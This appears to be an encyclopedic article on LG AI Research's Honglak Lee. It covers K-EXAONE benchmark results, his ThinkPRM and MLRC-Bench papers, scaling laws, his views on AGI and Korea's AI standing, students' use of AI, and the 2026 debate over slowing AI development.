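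K-EXAONE 2.5 followed on 9 November 2026. It is the second model with eight more weeks of development, and LG calls it a test of technology for the third. 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, gave LG's own measurements against two Chinese models:

| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating office tasks (AutomationBench) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
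| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Software development (SWE-bench Pro) | 59.2 | 58.4 | not reported |

By these scores, K-EXAONE 2.5 matches two capable open-weight models at this kind of work, but not the best models in the world. LG's headline claim, a gain of more than 70 percent across 24 measures, is harder to interpret. The previous model averaged 70.1 in July, and 70 percent more than that would be 119, so the November figure must come from different tests or a different way of combining them.

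By November LG was competing with Upstage and SK Telecom for the project's final selection. The companies also compete for staff. In August LG AI Research had asked a court to stop a researcher who had moved to Upstage from working there, but the court refused. Lim has promised a model that matches the global frontier by January 2027. That would take a much larger improvement than the one between the first two models, but K-EXAONE 2.5 suggests that LG can still gain a good deal from additional training.

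It is hard to tell how much of this is Lee's work. He is one of dozens of authors on the first K-EXAONE report, and he has publicly presented the laboratory's progress and direction. But Lim has usually spoken for the model at its releases and evaluations, and the EXAONE Lab, which develops it, has had its own leaders, first Lee Jin-sik and then Kim Yi-reun. Other people also did most of the work in the laboratory's 363 papers at leading AI conferences between its founding and July 2026. Honglak Lee's own research record in these years is easier to see in the papers from Ann Arbor.

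### Teaching a model to check reasoning

Two papers from April 2025 list Lee under both Michigan and LG AI Research. Each has a Michigan researcher as first author and Lu Wang, a Michigan professor, as last author. Lajanugen Logeswaran, Jaekyeom Kim and Moontae Lee of LG also worked on both.

One of them deals with checking a language model's reasoning. A model often solves more mathematics problems if it makes several attempts and a second model, the verifier, helps choose among them. Suppose three attempts give the answer 12 and two give 15. A simple vote picks 12. If the verifier scores the first three 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 and the other two 0.9 and 0.8, the totals are 0.5 for 12 and 1.7 for 15, so the choice is 15. A verifier that judges each step, not only the final answer, is called a process reward model.

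Training a process reward model usually takes many labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong. An ordinary language model can check the steps without these labels, but it works less well. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift such a checker's score by 3 to 4 points. Some checkers tried to solve the problem themselves, and others repeated themselves until they reached their output limit.

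Their solution, ThinkPRM, is a model that writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. For training data, they used an existing reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had labelled the steps. They kept a written check only if it was reasonably short, followed the required format and matched the human label on every step. They collected 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 labelled steps, and trained several reasoning models on them. Training the largest took four and a half hours on a single processor.

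The main comparison was with a conventional verifier built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM, trained on about 1 percent as many labels, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it also beat the conventional verifier by 8 percent on physics questions and by 4.5 percent on programming problems. Those two margins are imprecise because the tests had only 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the differences come to about seven questions and nine problems.

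ThinkPRM needed few human labels, but they mattered. When the researchers instead kept checks that were right about the final answer, whether or not they were right about the steps, they had almost twice as much data but got a clearly worse verifier. ThinkPRM has three weaknesses. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of how likely it is to be right. After it marks one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow. It also needs more computation than a conventional verifier because it writes out its reasoning.

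Lee's thesis had relied on a similar assumption, that a model that has already learned a lot from other data needs few labels for a new task. Other groups were doing similar work. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists ThinkPRM among several verifiers that write out their reasoning, and *ScalePRM* (2025) tried to train process reward models without correct answers to learn from, using extra computation for checking instead.

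### Testing AI agents on machine-learning research

The other paper, *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), tests whether AI agents can invent new machine learning methods. Earlier tests often used a language model to judge an agent's ideas, or set engineering tasks that required little invention. *MLRC-Bench* uses seven competitions from research conferences held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks include merging several language models into one, making a model forget selected data, and predicting rainfall from satellite images.

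An agent receives a description of the problem and working code for a simple baseline method. It can change the method but not the code that scores it, and it never sees the test data. In most tasks it has up to five hours and 50 steps to improve the method on separate development data. The researchers then run its best version on the hidden test, and they report the best of eight trials. The score is

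100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline),

so matching the baseline gives 0 and matching the best human entry gives 100. In a UK government implementation of *MLRC-Bench*, for example, the baseline for merging language models scores 0.0609 and the best human entry 0.0985. An agent that reached 0.0628 would have closed about 5 percent of the gap.

The top-scoring agent, which ran on an experimental version of Google's Gemini, averaged 9.3 over seven tasks. That average depends heavily on its score of 43.1 on rainfall, and over the other six tasks it falls to 3.7. Zhang and colleagues suspected that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions were easy to find online. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on most tasks but came last overall, with −5.2, because it scored −94.7 on making a model forget. The average is therefore an unreliable way to rank the agents, although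 all of them were clearly far behind the best people.

Weak ideas were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-4o ideas from the best human entries, its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5, though in a separate experiment human ideas raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Agents also had trouble debugging their code. The Gemini agent fixed only 17.2 percent of the errors it hit when running its programs.

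The result most likely to last is that a model's ratings of innovation gave no indication of whether a method worked. The researchers asked o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to rate how innovative each solution was. The correlation between its ratings and the solutions' performance was −0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is a good reason to distrust evaluations of AI research that depend on another model's assessment.

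The 9.3 figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because all the models tested came out in 2024 or early 2025 and agents have improved greatly since. It is unclear how much better newer agents would do on these seven tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's public results table, the *MLRC-Bench* page, covers seven agents, the same number as the original paper. A high score from a new model would also need careful interpretation, because the competitions are now two to four years old and the model's training data may include discussions of the winning solutions. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and planned to add new competitions as agents mastered the old ones.

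## Public statements on AGI, the pace of AI and Korea's position

LG or its laboratory published many of Lee's public statements about AI in general. LG's accounts of his early talks are mostly paraphrase, and its later interviews are edited conversations that also serve as publicity. Newspapers reported the rest, one of them through machine translation. The exact wording of his statements is therefore often unreliable.

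### Early talks, 2021 and 2022

At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul on 16 September 2021, Lee argued that successful AI needs four things: algorithms, computing infrastructure, data and a business model. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which research improves a business, and the business then pays for more computing and produces more data for further research. According to LG AI Research (2021), he also said that mastering AI means developing the capability oneself rather than using someone else's model. LG released the first EXAONE three months later, so he was partly defending the company's plans, but he took this position well before the government began supporting national models.

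In August 2022 he gave the keynote at a symposium of Korea's AI graduate schools. He said AI trained on labelled data did simple, repetitive work well but generalised poorly to the varied problems of the real world. He wanted to train agents to combine simple tasks and to learn which tasks depend on others. An agent that has learned that a kettle must be filled before it is boiled, for example, could apply this to a new recipe. LG quoted him as aiming for agents that perform well in any environment, whether as robots doing dangerous jobs or as software assistants. This resembles general AI, but he did not use that term.

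### Interviews as co-head, 2025

In the company interview after his promotion in July 2025, Lee said "human-centered AI" should solve humanity's hardest problems and amplify people's creativity, not only add convenience. He also said the laboratory would work for transparency and accountability "from the earliest stages of technology development". LG AI Research published no test, rule or deadline with these remarks, so outsiders have little to check.

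In its ethics report for 2025, LG AI Research defines accountability more specifically, as taking responsibility for its actions and decisions beyond what the law requires and being able to explain how it reached them. Publishing the report is a form of transparency, although the laboratory is reporting on itself.

On 4 September 2025 Lee and Woohyung Lim gave a joint interview to The Asia Business Daily, which used AI translation for its English version. Lee called the development of large language models "an unstoppable trend" and said that companies that start late get less for their money. Asked about an AI bubble, he conceded that some companies might be overvalued but said the technology's value would keep rising at a faster pace. That would not rule out a bubble, because prices can rise faster than value, as they did with internet shares in the late 1990s.

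### Scaling and AGI

Lee's most direct remarks on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with broad human-level ability, come from his conversation with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016. LG AI Research published it in two undated parts, some time after LG joined the national model project in August 2025. Honglak Lee said that earlier algorithms had raised great hopes and then stalled, while GPT models kept improving with more data. He said the scaling law was "still advancing without apparent limits", and that this raised hopes of AGI and even superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability.

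A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that their language models followed

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The table starts with a model of the size they trained and makes both N and D ten times larger at each step. The last column converts the loss into a number of equally likely tokens among which the model would be equally unsure.

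| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

The loss keeps falling, as Lee said, but the second hundredfold increase in computation brings only half the gain of the first, and no amount of scaling takes the loss below 1.69. Data may also run out, because another hundredfold increase would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. The formula also doesn't show which abilities a lower loss brings, so it cannot predict AGI.

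Direct measures of ability better support Lee's optimism about progress, though his explanation for it has held up less well. METR, which tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Larger models and more data explain only part of this. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from letting models reason for longer. Both use more computation but need little new human text.

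In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates much of the recent progress, but Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still held a similar view in October 2026. He said in Seoul that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He called for a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what comes next. Mathematics and software are large exceptions, and LeCun has a stake in the argument because he founded a company to build such systems.

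Lee may partly agree with him, having worked on world models for a decade and made them a priority at LG. In March 2026 ZDNet Korea published an interview with Lee under a headline about world models and going beyond the limits of "general-purpose AI". The headline is listed among the related articles in 장 (2026), *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*. That phrase can mean ordinary all-purpose models or AGI, so Lee's view of scaling is unclear from the headline alone.

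Lee did not define AGI in the conversation with Lee Sedol, and neither LG's accounts of his 2021 and 2022 talks nor the two 2025 interviews contain a definition. His hope is hard to test without one, because definitions vary widely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says AGI must be able to use the full range of cognitive abilities, according to Asia Economy's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which an AI could perhaps do while lacking some human abilities.

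### Korea's position

Lee Sedol asked how Korea would rate if the United States were a 10. Honglak Lee said "around 7", and Lee Sedol said this seemed high. Honglak Lee replied that Korea was not far behind when one looked for good models from outside the United States and China. This is a good reason to rank Korea third, but Korea could still be far behind the United States.

As a rough check, K-EXAONE scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in January 2026, about 64 percent of the best American models' score of about 50. The agreement with Lee's 7 is partly luck, because the index covers models and not chips, staff or industry. Korean developers also had a reason to aim at this index, because it counted for 25 of the 100 points in each of the national project's first two evaluations, as 김 (2026) reported in *아티피셜 애널리시스 "한국 AI 강점, 오픈웨이트·제조업…AGI도 키워야*.

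George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, assessed Korean AI at an LG event in Seoul on 14 September 2026. According to 강, he was speaking with Lee on the theme "The Global AI Landscape: Korea's Path Forward". Cameron said Korean AI had advanced quickly over the past year but its models were still less intelligent than the best American and Chinese ones. He thought they could compete on cost and on their fit with Korean language and industry. The cost of a task can differ more than a hundredfold between models, and companies can run open-weight models on their own hardware and adapt them. He also urged Korea to keep pursuing AGI alongside industrial models, because general intelligence is the basis for solving specialised problems. 김 attributed this advice to Cameron alone, so it is not evidence of Lee's view.

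Lee blamed Korea's gap mainly on a shortage of GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI. When Lee Sedol asked him which regulations he would change, Honglak Lee said regulation was not a major bottleneck for research and development at LG AI Research. Start-ups or hospitals using AI may face different rules. He compared public computing infrastructure to the expressways Korea once built, and thought government support could fill the gap over two or three years. In their joint interview with The Asia Business Daily, he and Lim called their infrastructure "absolutely insufficient" next to the state support for Chinese companies. LG receives some of the Korean government's support, so it has an interest in the argument.

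He was also concerned about robots, and told Lee Sedol that China's advantage was in making them cheaply and training them well enough to have basic intelligence. He wanted Korea to make physical AI a long-term priority and use it across its manufacturing industries.

Lee's case for domestic language models is largely about data. Without its own models, he argued, Korea would have to rely on ChatGPT and similar services and would be "handing all our data over to foreign companies", leaving Korean developers with less data to build good models. He also wanted to foster Korean AI chipmakers as part of the same ecosystem.

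However, a Korean company can keep its data at home without a Korean model by running an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, where the developer never sees the data. Even for paid services, "all our data" is too strong. OpenAI, for instance, has said since 2023 that it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees.

Independence is a better argument for domestic models. A foreign developer can stop releasing its weights or change the licence on its next model, and Korea would then need people who know how to train large models. People learn this mainly by training them, which fits what Lee said in 2021 about building one's own capability. In the joint interview, it was Lim who made the political case that Korea must not become technologically dependent, because AI affects daily work, shared norms and national culture. Independence is a good reason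 to keep capable teams in the country, but a weaker reason to spend whatever it takes to match the world's best models.

### Students and AI tools

In the second part of the conversation, Lee said he worried that students who rely heavily on generative AI put less effort into reflecting and learning to think. He said his own generation had agonised over difficult assignments for days, which was inefficient but trained them to judge whether their writing did what they wanted and how to improve it. He expected the gap between people who use AI well and those who don't to widen, and called for education in using it. LG AI Research also quoted his description of the ideal recruit as someone who works with AI to produce far better results rather than merely copying its answers.

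Lee offered no data, but an experiment supports his worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

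In the first part of the conversation, Lee suggested letting people use AI freely on challenging assignments in education, with the aim of getting the best possible result. The two positions are compatible if the assignments are hard enough that copying the AI's answer does not produce good work.

### The slowdown debate, September 2026

At the September 2026 event, Lee also commented on calls to slow AI development. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) credited with starting the debate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call. Nam quoted Lee as saying he hadn't "seen any evidence that companies are really slowing down". If anything, he said, they had accelerated their computing and research and development, and he did not expect that to slow. He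 thought they were becoming more cautious about release and testing more carefully internally because of concerns over model risks and cyberattacks.

Lee described what companies do and predicted what they would do next. He did not say whether they should slow down or how serious he considered the risks. In the subheading of Nam's article, Lee doubts the call itself, which goes further than the quotations. The headline of 서 (2026), *AI에 브레이크?*, also suggests that LG was ruling out a slowdown, but the summary beneath it reports only that the laboratory expected competition in research and development to speed up.

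Others in the Korean debate did take a position. LeCun opposed a slowdown and dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of Korea's national AI strategy committee, said on 1 October that the risks had grown but that Korea needed its own safe frontier AI to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee proposed strengthening testing and control more quickly while continuing to build that capability (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*).

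Two days was too short for Amodei's call to have had a visible effect, so Lee's evidence must have been about earlier behaviour. He was right about computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said in February that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice the previous year's amount. LG did not slow down after the call either, and released K-EXAONE 2.5 eight weeks later. Lee's claim about caution is harder to check, because most of the testing he described happens inside the companies.
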